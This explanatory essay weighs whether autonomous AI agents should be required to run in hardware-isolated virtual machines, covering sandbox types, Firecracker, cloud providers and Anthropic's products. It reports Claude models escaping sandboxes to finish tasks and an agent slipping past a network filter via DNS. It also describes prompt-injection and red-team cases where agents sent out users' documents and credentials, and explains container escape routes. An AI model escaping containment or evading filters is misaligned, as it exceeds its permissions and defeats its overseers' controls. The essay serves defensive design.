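# Should autonomous AI agents be required to run behind hardware-enforced isolation?

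## What hardware-enforced isolation is and what a mandate would mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions without a person directing each one. For example, when a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent reads the source files, runs the tests, installs a missing package, edits the code and proposes the change for merging. Hardware-enforced isolation is one way to limit the damage such an agent can do. The agent's commands run inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the processor keeps the simulated computer separate from the real one. Many agents now run under weaker limits or none. A mandate would make hardware-enforced isolation a condition of deploying them.

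An agent started from an ordinary terminal has the same access as the developer. It can read and change the files in the developer's account, including other projects and saved cloud passwords. It can run any program through the shell and open network connections, and it holds credentials such as a key for the model provider and often a token for the code repository. Ghosh (2026) observes in *Tracekit Box* that even a small repair job needs the network, credentials and a way to hand back work, and that each of these can also be used to do harm. The agent can send data out over the network, including any credential it can read. The work it returns may include automation files that run unattended the next time someone uploads the code.

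An attacker can cause this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. It can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox just to finish their task.

### The ladder of isolation

Ways of confining a program differ in what has to break before the confined code can reach the host, the machine it runs on. With no isolation, nothing has to break, because the agent already runs directly on the host. The only check is a prompt asking the user to approve each action, and people tire of reading these prompts. This seems to be the usual arrangement. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited through his own network and a university forum,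 and he treats the figure as an informal signal.

The first level of isolation is the operating-system sandbox, in which the host's kernel blocks the agent from certain files, network connections and system calls (requests to the kernel). The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices for every program. macOS has a sandboxing mechanism called Seatbelt, and Linux users often use a tool called bubblewrap. Code can escape through a flaw in the host kernel or a gap in the rules, and gaps are easy to leave. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into its coding agent, Claude Code, confines shell commands, but the agent's own file tools and add-ons run directly on the host. A separate program can sandbox the whole agent, but a session that can write to the agent's configuration files can still plant a command there that runs unconfined at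 the next launch, without exploiting a kernel flaw.

A container packages a program with its own view of files and processes. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Linux builds one from kernel features that separate resources, limit their use and filter system calls. The code inside still calls the host kernel directly, so one exploitable flaw behind any permitted call is enough for it to escape. A stricter filter helps but breaks software, since a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224. In the Dirty Cow attack described in gVisor's *Security Model*, a malicious program opened a particular system file, or used a particular system call, and set several threads racing until it controlled a page of memory that belonged to the system. The software that starts containers is a second weak point. Huici's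 *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* lists three 2025 flaws in runc, a common program for starting containers, and reports that attackers were exploiting them by mid-2026. Huici heads a company that sells virtual-machine infrastructure and chose his list of escapes to support his argument, but the vulnerabilities on it are public and numbered.

gVisor itself is an example of the next rung, a user-space kernel. A component named the Sentry answers the program's system calls and passes none of them straight through. The Sentry may make only a short list of host calls of its own, and in the default configuration that list leaves out creating network sockets. An attacker therefore needs a flaw in the Sentry and then a second flaw in the host kernel, within reach of the short list. The drawback is that the Sentry's developers have to write their own version of every kernel feature a program might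 want.

A microVM gives the agent its own complete kernel, and the designers assume the agent will take over that kernel. To reach the host, the agent must then break either the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, or the emulated devices through which the virtual machine uses disk and network. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, emulates only a few devices: disk, network, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. A further sandbox limits the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the device code must still break the host kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM, the part of the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel, would not need that last step.

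A full virtual machine has the same processor boundary as a microVM such as Firecracker, but more software around it. QEMU, which is usually paired with KVM, emulates more than 40 devices in over 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker has about 50,000 lines. A flaw in any of those devices may let code escape. A full virtual machine therefore does not really provide stronger isolation than a microVM, and measured by exposed code it is slightly weaker, but it can run more kinds of system, such as Windows. Both take much longer to start and use more memory than an ordinary process unless someone has worked hard to prevent it, as Amazon did with Firecracker.

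A separate physical machine shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor that an agent could attack to reach other computers. The agent can reach them only over the network, by exploiting a flaw in a service it can contact or by using a password it holds.

### How the processor holds the boundary

Processors have long helped keep programs apart by reserving a privileged level for the kernel, and in that sense even a container relies on hardware. Virtualization features add a second division, which Intel (2023) describes in its processor developer's manual. The hypervisor runs in root operation and has full control of the machine, while everything inside the virtual machine, known as the guest, runs in non-root operation. The guest's kernel still runs at the privilege level it was written for, so unmodified Linux works there. But certain instructions and events now cause a VM exit instead of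 having their usual effect. In a VM exit, the processor stops the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor at an entry point the hypervisor set in advance. The hypervisor deals with the cause and then resumes the guest.

A virtual machine translates memory addresses twice. On an ordinary computer, the kernel keeps a table that maps the addresses a program uses to places in physical memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can map any place in that memory. In a virtual machine, the guest's table produces only an intermediate address. The processor looks up that address in a second table, which the hypervisor maintains (University of Crete lecture slides, 2025). Each entry in Intel's version of the second table records whether the guest may read, write or execute a given block of memory. If the entry is missing or forbids the access, the processor triggers a VM exit.

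Suppose the coding agent's commands have taken over the guest kernel and try to read the host's passwords, which are stored in the same memory chips. The commands can rewrite the guest's table, but the processor translates any address they put there again through the hypervisor's table. That table has no entry leading to the host's memory, so no address the commands choose can reach the passwords.

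The hardware performs the check, but the hypervisor that fills in the second table is software, and so are the emulated devices. According to Oracle's documentation, any attempt by the guest to use a device, even from its kernel, causes a VM exit so that the hypervisor can imitate the device. Code on the host side then interprets and carries out a request written by the guest. A mistake in that code, such as failing to check a length, can let the guest run instructions outside the virtual machine. The gVisor developers add that some of this code runs in the host kernel and can be more complicated than a plain system call.

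The processor itself can also leak data. Side-channel attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker infer another program's data from traces it leaves in shared parts of the chip, and Agache and colleagues write that no single layer of a system can stop all of them. Amazon's precautions include turning off the feature that lets one processor core run two threads at once.

Running a program in a virtual machine instead of a container reduces the amount of code one has to trust to keep the host safe. Huici puts the figures at about 250,000 lines for a virtual machine and 40 million for a container, but that ratio exaggerates the advantage of his product. He counts only KVM for the virtual machine, although KVM runs inside Linux and depends on it. For the container he counts the entire Linux source tree, most of which no single machine ever loads. A better argument for virtual machines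 comes from research cited by Agache and colleagues at Amazon, which found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. Agache and colleagues find that a virtual machine's software mostly calls kernel functions in that frequently used code, whereas a program in a container can seek out rarely used ones.

gVisor's developers draw a more sceptical moral. Some versions of gVisor use the same processor features to intercept system calls faster, without emulating any devices, and the developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure (or less) merely by being there. That is a fair objection to a rule that would only ask whether the hardware is in use.

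### Place, connections, credentials

Sandboxing an agent, often spoken of as one decision, involves at least three: where the agent's code runs, what it may connect to, and what its credentials permit. The ladder covers only where the code runs.

Prasakis draws two boundaries around a sandbox. The host boundary protects the developer's machine, and the network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and everybody else from the agent. A microVM with an unrestricted internet connection has a strong host boundary but no network boundary. Outbound network control, usually a list of permitted destinations, adds an incomplete network boundary. Anthropic describes a case in which its agent followed instructions hidden in a file and, without breaking out of its virtual machine, uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The list permitted that destination because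 the product cannot work without it. Ghosh mentions another route, which OpenAI reported in September 2026. An agent in a training sandbox contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet names, which the network filter did not cover.

Isolation also doesn't limit what an agent can do with its credentials. If the coding agent holds a token that can deploy code to a company's live servers, it can break those servers from inside a secure virtual machine, because the servers accept requests made with that token. The remedies are to give the agent a token with fewer permissions or to keep the token away from it. Ghosh's own system puts a placeholder in the virtual machine, and a program on the host swaps in the real key only on requests to the service the key is meant for.

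His design also shows that the three questions are related. The virtual machine has no network card, so the agent can reach the outside only through a few channels that the host serves, and the host applies the rules on connections and secrets at those channels. An agent that has taken over its guest kernel still cannot switch those rules off. Beyond protecting the host, the main benefit of hardware isolation is probably that it lets other controls run where the agent cannot disable them. But those controls are separate software that somebody has to write, and they can fail in their own ways. Ghosh concedes that his system controls whom the agent may talk to but not what it tells them.

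### The argument for a requirement

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on the expected harm, since not every failure does the maximum damage. They write that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius keeps growing. They now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

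Expected damage can rise even as failures become rarer. Suppose an early coding assistant fails badly once in 1,000 tasks and can do up to $2,000 of damage each time, so its expected damage is at most $2 a task. Its successor fails only once in 10,000 tasks but can do up to $500,000 of damage, which raises the maximum to $50 a task, 25 times as much. The case for requiring a limit on the agent's environment is that it reduces the possible damage whatever the model does.

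Whether this supports requiring *hardware* isolation depends on where the damage would occur. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $100,000 of the $500,000 is on the developer's laptop and $400,000 is in live servers that the agent's credentials can reach. A perfect virtual machine would lower the ceiling from $50 to $40 a task, whereas credentials that can't affect the servers would lower it to $10. The virtual machine should also be compared with the next weaker option, an operating-system sandbox. If one bad failure in 20 would break out of the sandbox, the laptop's share is already only 50 cents a task, which is the most that a virtual machine could save.

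The value of everything else on the host matters more than anything about the agent. If the agent runs on a cloud server shared with hundreds of other customers, and $50 million is at stake on that host, the same one-in-20 chance is worth $250 a task, and the virtual machine looks cheap.

Two things could change this calculation. First, agents may get better at breaking out. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A sandbox that held last year's agent may not hold next year's, so a supporter of hardware isolation will want the extra margin before it is needed. Second, the same engineers point out that strong isolation lets people relax their oversight, which is convenient but may let more failures reach whatever the isolation does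 not cover.

### Forms a mandate can take

A mandated baseline is a minimum security measure that a government or another body makes a condition of operating. A law binds everyone within its jurisdiction and can carry penalties, but legislatures are slow to write technical rules and slower to revise them. A procurement condition binds only those who want to sell to a particular purchaser, though that can be most of an industry when the purchaser is a national government. Under an industry contract, companies that depend on one another's recognition agree to a rule, and a company that breaks it loses that recognition. The owner of a platform, such as an app store or an operating system, can refuse software that does not comply. An insurer can make the measure a condition of cover, but may find out only after a loss whether the customer told the truth about having it in place. Each of these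 mandates can require a specific technique or only a result, and the choice matters a good deal for agents.

Employers make rules of this kind too, and a stronger measure can be harder for them to enforce. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can itself enforce only its built-in shell sandbox across an organisation, through centrally managed settings. A company that wants every session inside a virtual machine has to use other tools to stop its staff from installing the agent anywhere else. In the same documentation, Anthropic tells users who switch off permission prompts always to isolate the agent, but lets them choose between a container, a virtual machine and an operating-system sandbox that wraps the whole process.

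Engineers disagree about which kind of isolation is right. Huici holds that only virtual machines are adequate for customers who do not trust one another. Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but considers the comparison with Apple's Seatbelt unsettled, because it depends on the threat. The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, thinks that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, but that tests of an agent's hacking ability need a system of defences. For general use, akingscote prefers gVisor nested among other layers, with constant monitoring. Anthropic's engineers would match the isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is doing.

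People who hold any of these views can disagree about whether isolation should be required. Someone who thinks virtual machines are the best choice may still oppose requiring them for every agent, because a laptop and a shared server pose different risks. Someone else may favour a mandate because operators who skip isolation save its cost, while their customers and neighbours bear part of the damage. Others may want a mandate that covers connections and credentials instead, because they expect the larger losses to come through those.

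## How cloud providers came to put customers' code in virtual machines

Cloud providers faced a version of this problem long before anyone deployed AI agents. They run strangers' code, often for several customers on the same server at once, and they settled on virtual machines although no law required it. The best-documented case is Lambda, which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched in 2014. A customer uploads a small program, called a function, and AWS runs it whenever an event such as a web request or a new file triggers it.

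### From one virtual machine per customer to one per function

According to Agache and colleagues, AWS Lambda has run different customers' code in different virtual machines from the start. In the first design, containers separated only the functions of a single customer. In 2018, AWS began moving Lambda to Firecracker, its microVM software, which made virtual machines small enough for every function to have its own.

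The engineers complained that the old design's containers forced them to choose between blocking system calls and running whatever software customers brought, and that its fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill efficiently. A function may need only 128 MB of memory while a server may have 1 TB, so filling a server could require 8,000 functions. The engineers wanted isolation to use no more than about 10% of memory and processor time. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), customers were also asking for faster scaling and lower latency, which AWS could not provide with traditional virtual machines.

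The AWS team considered and rejected several lighter designs. The engine that runs a programming language such as JavaScript can keep several customers' programs apart inside one process, with very little overhead. But many Lambda customers upload compiled Linux programs, which such an engine cannot run, and programs that share a process are more exposed to side-channel attacks. Unikernels, tiny operating systems made for one application, start quickly but do not run ordinary Linux software unchanged. Some research hypervisors were much smaller than the usual ones, but the team judged them too immature and too tied to particular hardware.

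The Firecracker team kept KVM, the part of the hypervisor inside Linux, and replaced QEMU, the large program that usually emulates the devices. They started from the virtual machine software in Google's Chrome OS and mostly deleted code, including the drivers for USB and graphics processors. The emulated keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code and the disk about 1,400. They also gave the guest a virtual disk instead of access to a folder on the host, so that the guest's own kernel organises the files and an attacker can't reach the host's large and complicated file-system code. The drawback is that Firecracker cannot run Windows without significant changes or move a running machine to another server.

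### What Firecracker costs

Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM starts running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and that one server can create up to 150 microVMs a second. In their tests, Firecracker, once configured, booted about twice as fast as QEMU. Much of the speed comes from the stripped-down guest kernel. Booting the standard Ubuntu kernel in the same set-up took 900 milliseconds longer, so an operator who uses an ordinary kernel loses most of the benefit.

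Firecracker itself uses about 3 MB of memory for each virtual machine, against 131 MB for QEMU. Neither figure includes the guest's kernel, which uses some of the memory the customer has paid for. Disk and network performance was weaker. A guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits a second over the network where the host reached 44. That was enough for Lambda, but slow disk reads might delay a coding agent that installs packages and compiles software. The team expected to improve disk reads, and the tests used Firecracker 0.20, whereas Ghosh's agent sandbox now runs version 1.17.

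None of these figures measures how well the virtual machines keep customers apart. Agache and colleagues call isolation "stubbornly qualitative" and base their confidence on the design, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and extensive testing. They all worked for AWS, though they published the data and scripts behind the performance tests.

AWS moved its internal users to Firecracker first, then hundreds of thousands of customers. The engineers describe only small problems, such as a misconfiguration that slowed domain name lookups and a few bugs exposed by changes in program timing. This may be more useful for a mandate than the boot times, because it suggests that much existing software can move into a microVM without being rewritten.

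AWS also had a strong financial reason to isolate customers well. A provider must own enough capacity for peak demand but earns money on average use, so it wants its customers' peaks to fall at different times. Agache and colleagues point out that this requires unrelated workloads, since functions from the same application, and to some extent the same industry, get busy together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 functions each use one unit of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and that demand follows a bell curve. To meet demand 99.99% of the time, the provider needs about 472 units if the functions all rise and fall together, but only about 137 if they are independent. Putting unrelated customers on the same server is therefore very profitable, provided they cannot reach one another. In production, AWS promises customers up to ten times as much memory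 and processor time as its servers have.

### From functions to agents

Lambda limited a function to 15 minutes until November 2026, when AWS doubled the limit. An agent may work for hours and has to keep its files between steps. In June 2026 AWS launched a separate service for such work, Lambda MicroVMs. According to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026), each user session or agent gets its own Firecracker machine with up to 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and the service preserves the machine's state for up to eight hours. In its announcement, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, AWS offers the service for code generated by users or AI systems and reports that Firecracker handles over 15 trillion Lambda calls a month.

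Other companies sell much the same thing. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) calls microVMs the sandbox of choice on agent platforms and names Amazon's AgentCore and a smaller company, E2B. Docker, best known for containers, now runs agents in microVMs too. Its president, Mark Cavage, says in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". This is a notable concession from Docker, though Cavage made it while launching the company's alternative to containers.

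Google's Cloud Run sandboxes, which entered public preview in July 2026, start at no extra charge inside an instance the customer already rents. According to @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026), code in a sandbox has no outbound network access unless the customer enables it, and cannot read the surrounding service's environment variables or fetch its cloud credentials.

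AWS went further with Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). Customers who run many containers on a virtual server rented from AWS can use them to put an individual container in its own lightweight virtual machine, with its own kernel. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that AWS offers this in all its commercial regions, on supported server types, at no additional charge. Customers still pay for the server capacity and for any AWS service that manages their containers. One mode protects the host and neighbouring containers from the sandbox. A second, confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators, and can withhold secrets until the sandbox has proved cryptographically what code it is running.

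Nitro, AWS's own virtualization system, enforces the boundary. Mark Ryland, the company's director of security, told an interviewer that the Nitro hypervisor only divides up the processor and memory, while separate computers in the same enclosure handle networking and storage. A virtual machine that attacks its emulated network card is therefore attacking a different computer from the one that runs other customers' code.

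AWS advertises "near-native performance" for these sandboxes, which seems overstated given the limits in its documentation. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that a sandbox cannot use a graphics processor, that a server can hold at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and that customers get half the compute on servers whose processor cores run two threads at once. AWS probably set the last limit because of the same worry about side channels that led it to switch off that feature for Lambda. Because the price stays the same, a job that keeps its processors busy on those servers could cost twice as much per unit of work. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model would lose far less.

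### Memory that rises and falls

That waiting also costs the provider money. An agent's virtual machine usually holds the harness, the program that assembles the text for the model, calls it and runs the tools it asks for, while the model itself runs elsewhere. According to Wu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the virtual machine is nearly idle while the harness waits for an answer. When the model asks for something like a large test run, memory use jumps until the tool exits. The host often keeps that memory assigned to the virtual machine afterwards, so the provider pays for close to the peak amount for as long as the session lasts.

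Providers usually recover memory from a virtual machine in one of two ways, and neither suits agents. The host can move pages that haven't been used for a while to disk. But it cannot distinguish the harness's idle data, which the harness will soon need again, from data left behind by a finished tool, so it wastes effort saving data that is no longer needed. The host can also reduce the virtual machine's memory, but an amount that is enough for a waiting harness may be too little for the next tool, and nobody knows how much that tool will need until the model has chosen it.

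Wu and colleagues' system, Tide, uses information available in the harness about when it is waiting and when a tool has finished. A helper program in the guest passes this information to the hypervisor. Tide keeps the harness's memory and each tool's memory in separate blocks. The hypervisor can move the harness's block to disk during a long wait, and it discards a tool's block when the tool exits. The guest's nominal size stays the same, so the next tool can use as much memory as it needs.

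To test this, the researchers replayed recordings of three coding agents (OpenCode, OpenClaude and Codex) doing six tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, on Firecracker with and without Tide. They added up the host memory each run held over time, so a gigabyte held for two minutes counts twice as much as one held for one minute. Tide reduced the total by 45.3% for OpenCode, 41.0% for OpenClaude and 34.2% for Codex, and the harness took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively.

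The sample is small, with 18 recordings, one for each task and agent. The researchers also subtracted the memory in use at the start of each replay, so the percentage saving on a whole virtual machine would be smaller. They compared Tide only with other virtual machines. A provider that uses containers could also move an idle harness to disk, so the percentages do not measure how much more memory hardware isolation needs than containers do. They do suggest that much of the memory an agent's virtual machine holds is idle at any given moment.

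### The bill for 1,000 sessions

Whether start-up time matters depends on how often an operator starts a machine. A 125-millisecond start-up adds 0.0017% to a two-hour task. Ghosh reports that his end-to-end test, which downloads a system image, boots the machine and runs 13 checks, takes 28.5 seconds. Adding that to the same task would lengthen it by only 0.4%. Both percentages are calculated from the published times.

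Starting a fresh machine for a tool call that takes 50 milliseconds adds 125 milliseconds, making the call three and a half times as long. If one machine is kept for a whole session of 200 such calls, the start-up adds only about 0.6 milliseconds to each. Lambda similarly reuses a machine for successive calls of the same function for up to 12 hours. It also keeps a few machines booted in reserve, and one spare is enough for every eight new machines needed per second. Reuse weakens the isolation a little, because anything malicious that one call leaves in the machine is still there for the next.

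Firecracker is known for its low overhead of about 3 MB per virtual machine, which comes to about 3 GB for 1,000 concurrent sessions, compared with 131 GB for QEMU. If each session, while idle, also held an average of 1 GB beyond what it had at the start (an invented figure), savings like those in the Tide experiment would recover between 342 and 453 GB of the 1,000 GB total. That is over a hundred times Firecracker's own overhead. Nitro Sandboxes allows at most five sessions per virtual processor, so the same 1,000 sessions would need at least 200 virtual processors, however little work they do.

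### Where hardware isolation is expensive

Graphics processors are the clearest difficulty. To let a guest use one directly, the host must hand over the physical device, configure the hardware that restricts which memory the device can reach, and run virtual machine software that supports the handover, which Firecracker does not. Northflank's *GPU sandboxes* says that most sandbox platforms offer no graphics processors for this reason. Northflank sells sandboxes that have them, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but AWS lists the same limit for its own product. Most agents are unaffected, because the model they call runs on somebody else's graphics processors. An agent that trains models or runs simulations does need one, and a rule that demanded a microVM would force the agent's operator to change platforms or seek an exemption. The gap may be closing, since AWS announced in November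 2026 that Lambda can run on graphics processors.

Many companies also rent virtual servers and would have to run a virtual machine inside a virtual machine. This nested virtualization is slower in principle, because when the inner guest needs its hypervisor, the processor first hands control to the outermost hypervisor, which must pass the event inward. It is also not available everywhere. Techzine's *AWS breidt EC2 uit met ondersteuning voor geneste virtualisatie* reports that AWS has added it on three families of servers with recent Intel processors. Before that, AWS customers in practice had to rent a whole physical machine, as in AWS's 2024 guide *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers*. Agache and colleagues ran their tests on a physical server with 48 cores and 384 GB of memory, far more than a firm with three or four agents could use. Nitro Sandboxes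 avoid nesting because AWS runs each sandbox beside the customer's server instead of inside it, but only AWS's customers can use them.

Some hosts offer no hardware virtualization because the processor is old, the feature is switched off, or the provider does not pass it through to rented servers. A user-space kernel such as gVisor still works on these hosts. A rule that accepted only hardware isolation would force the operator to move to another host, which could be a small firm's largest compliance cost. Hardware isolation causes further problems on a user's own computer, as Anthropic found when it built its desktop products.

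### From adoption to obligation

A supporter of a mandate can argue from this history that the technique is proven and cheap. Firecracker has run customers' code since 2018, and some services now let a customer turn on hardware isolation with one line of configuration and no fee. Such a requirement would be hard to call unreasonable for an ordinary agent on a large cloud.

"Cheap" seems fair for those agents. "Proven" needs qualifying, because providers publish how many calls they serve but not how many attacks their virtual machines have stopped. Vaughan-Nichols tells readers they can trust Nitro because it has been in production for nearly a decade. Saidi makes a better argument in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, which is that AWS is formally verifying its hypervisor, meaning it is proving mathematically that the software meets a written specification. But Saidi is a vice-president of AWS,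 and the proof covers only AWS's hypervisor, while a mandate would cover everyone's. Years of serving ordinary customers also don't show how well the boundary would hold against a capable agent trying to escape, a question the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 made urgent.

Opponents reply that providers adopted virtual machines because they would have borne the loss themselves. If one Lambda customer could read another's data, AWS could lose both customers and many others. Virtual machines also let AWS pack unrelated customers tightly onto one server, a benefit most operators of agents would not get. A firm that runs its own agent on its own server has no neighbouring customers to protect and no spare capacity to sell them. Lambda's original design supports the opponents' argument, since AWS used only containers to separate functions that belonged to the same customer.

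But the customer had chosen to run those functions. An agent writes its own commands, and a stranger can influence them through prompt injection. A firm that runs an agent may therefore be running code that a stranger has partly shaped, even if it has no strangers as customers. The agent's host may also hold other people's records. Suppose, using invented figures, that a virtual machine costs the firm $1,000 a year, and that escapes would cost the firm an average of $600 a year and the people whose records are on the host another $5,000. The firm saves $400 a year by going without the virtual machine, although using one would prevent $5,600 of harm. If the host held only the firm's own files, the $5,000 would disappear and the firm would be right to go without the virtual machine.

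The case for requiring hardware isolation therefore depends on whose data and systems an escaped agent could damage, and the popularity of microVMs among cloud providers is little help in judging that. A rule for companies that host other people's agents would mostly require what the leading ones already do. It could still be worth having, because a low-priced provider can skip the isolation and its customers would find that hard to detect. For firms that run their own agents, the argument for a rule is decent if the host holds other people's records and weak otherwise.

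AWS, Docker, Northflank and Huici's company all have a commercial interest in a mandate, because it would require people to buy the stronger isolation that they sell and recommend for agents. AWS's earlier conduct is more persuasive than its current advertising, since it separated Lambda's customers with virtual machines years before it had agent sandboxes to sell.

Nitro Sandboxes are also off by default. If many agent operators who hold other people's data left this free setting off, that would be good evidence for a mandate. As a milder first step, a provider could turn the setting on by default for containers that run agents and let customers switch it off for jobs that need a graphics processor.

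## Anthropic's three products and their three kinds of isolation

Cloud providers isolate agents on their own servers, where they choose the hardware and have staff to maintain it. An agent on a laptop is harder to isolate because the laptop's owner wants it to work on the files already there and may not know what a virtual machine is. Anthropic sells both kinds of agent, and in May 2026 its engineers described how they confine three of them. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container. Claude Code, the coding agent, has an operating-system sandbox, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, began in a full virtual machine.

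Anthropic wrote this account itself, and the usage figures come from data that only Anthropic holds. The account is more candid than most, since it describes several attacks that worked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) praised it. He had often complained that makers of sandboxes document them too thinly for him to know how far to trust them.

### Claude.ai and Claude Code

When someone asks claude.ai to analyse a spreadsheet, Claude may write a short program and run it. The program runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, and the container's files last only for that session. The agent has no access to the user's computer, so it can't damage the computer, but it also can't work in the user's own folders.

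That leaves Anthropic's own systems and its other customers to protect. AWS chose virtual machines for the same job, and Anthropic's engineers don't explain why they preferred gVisor. They say they devoted little of their review to gVisor because skilled attackers had been testing it for years, so they concentrated on the newer parts they had written themselves.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine because it needs the files, tools and network connection there. At first it could read files without asking, but needed the user's permission to change files, run shell commands or use the network. The engineers thought this reasonable because most of its users can read shell commands and already install software from strangers several times a week.

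Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts and approving about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox as a remedy. Inside it, Claude can read files and write to the project folder, but has no network access by default. Because the host's kernel enforces these limits, Claude Code doesn't need to prompt the user for each command that stays within them. The number of prompts fell by 84%.

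### How well people review commands

An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence of carelessness. By then users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to say no when they were paying attention.

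The same article describes an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. If that decline holds for real users, an 84% cut in prompts should also help people judge the remaining prompts better.

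The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic was also replacing the prompts when it published the result, so it had a reason to make them look bad. But the prompts performed too poorly for either point to change the conclusion. Even if real users were three times as attentive, they would approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

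In the replacement, auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews risky actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. Together, the classifier and the testers would have missed 110 commands, or just over 10%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

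These misses are the argument for a firm boundary, which still applies when every reviewer has been fooled. Anthropic describes an internal security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine request from a colleague, but its set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Either keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection to the outside address would have stopped the theft.

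An operating-system sandbox can do both of those things. The figures on prompts show that human review is weak, but they don't compare kinds of boundary, and the 84% reduction came from a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine might have done as well, but nothing here suggests it would have done better. Showing that the boundary must be a hypervisor would require cases where an agent or attacker escaped a sandbox but would not have escaped a virtual machine. Anthropic reports that Claude has escaped sandboxes to finish its tasks, but it doesn't say what kind of sandboxes they were.

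Three flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code come closer. In the simplest, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The built-in sandbox didn't help because it covers only the shell commands the agent runs later. Running the whole program in a virtual machine would have confined the damage, but an operating-system sandbox would have done much the same, so how much of the program was isolated mattered more than the type of isolation.

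Many people run agents without isolation or review. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Some of those users may have put the agent in a container or virtual machine first, as the company advises, but Prasakis's survey suggests that most coding agent users have not.

### A virtual machine for office workers

Claude Cowork handles general office tasks, using the documents in a folder the user selects. Anthropic's engineers didn't think users should have to judge whether a shell command that finds and deletes files was safe. They wanted a boundary that was always on, so the first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. The engineers wrote that Claude could see only the selected folder and a settings folder on the host.

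The first version of Cowork had an advantage over Claude Code's sandbox because it had no means of exempting commands from isolation. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command exempted. The designer of an operating-system sandbox could also leave out exemptions.

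This design made Cowork less reliable. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't even help the user find out why. The engineers therefore moved the agent loop, which consults the model and decides what to do next, out of the virtual machine and ran only code inside it. They also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software. These had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated. Servers that needed something on the host, such as a database, had to run there anyway.

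Anthropic believes that moving the loop weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still confines the code Claude writes. This seems to understate the risk slightly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's file tools and web requests in a local session now also run directly on the user's computer, where the application's own permission rules limit them. A mistake in those rules could expose files that a properly configured virtual machine would have hidden.

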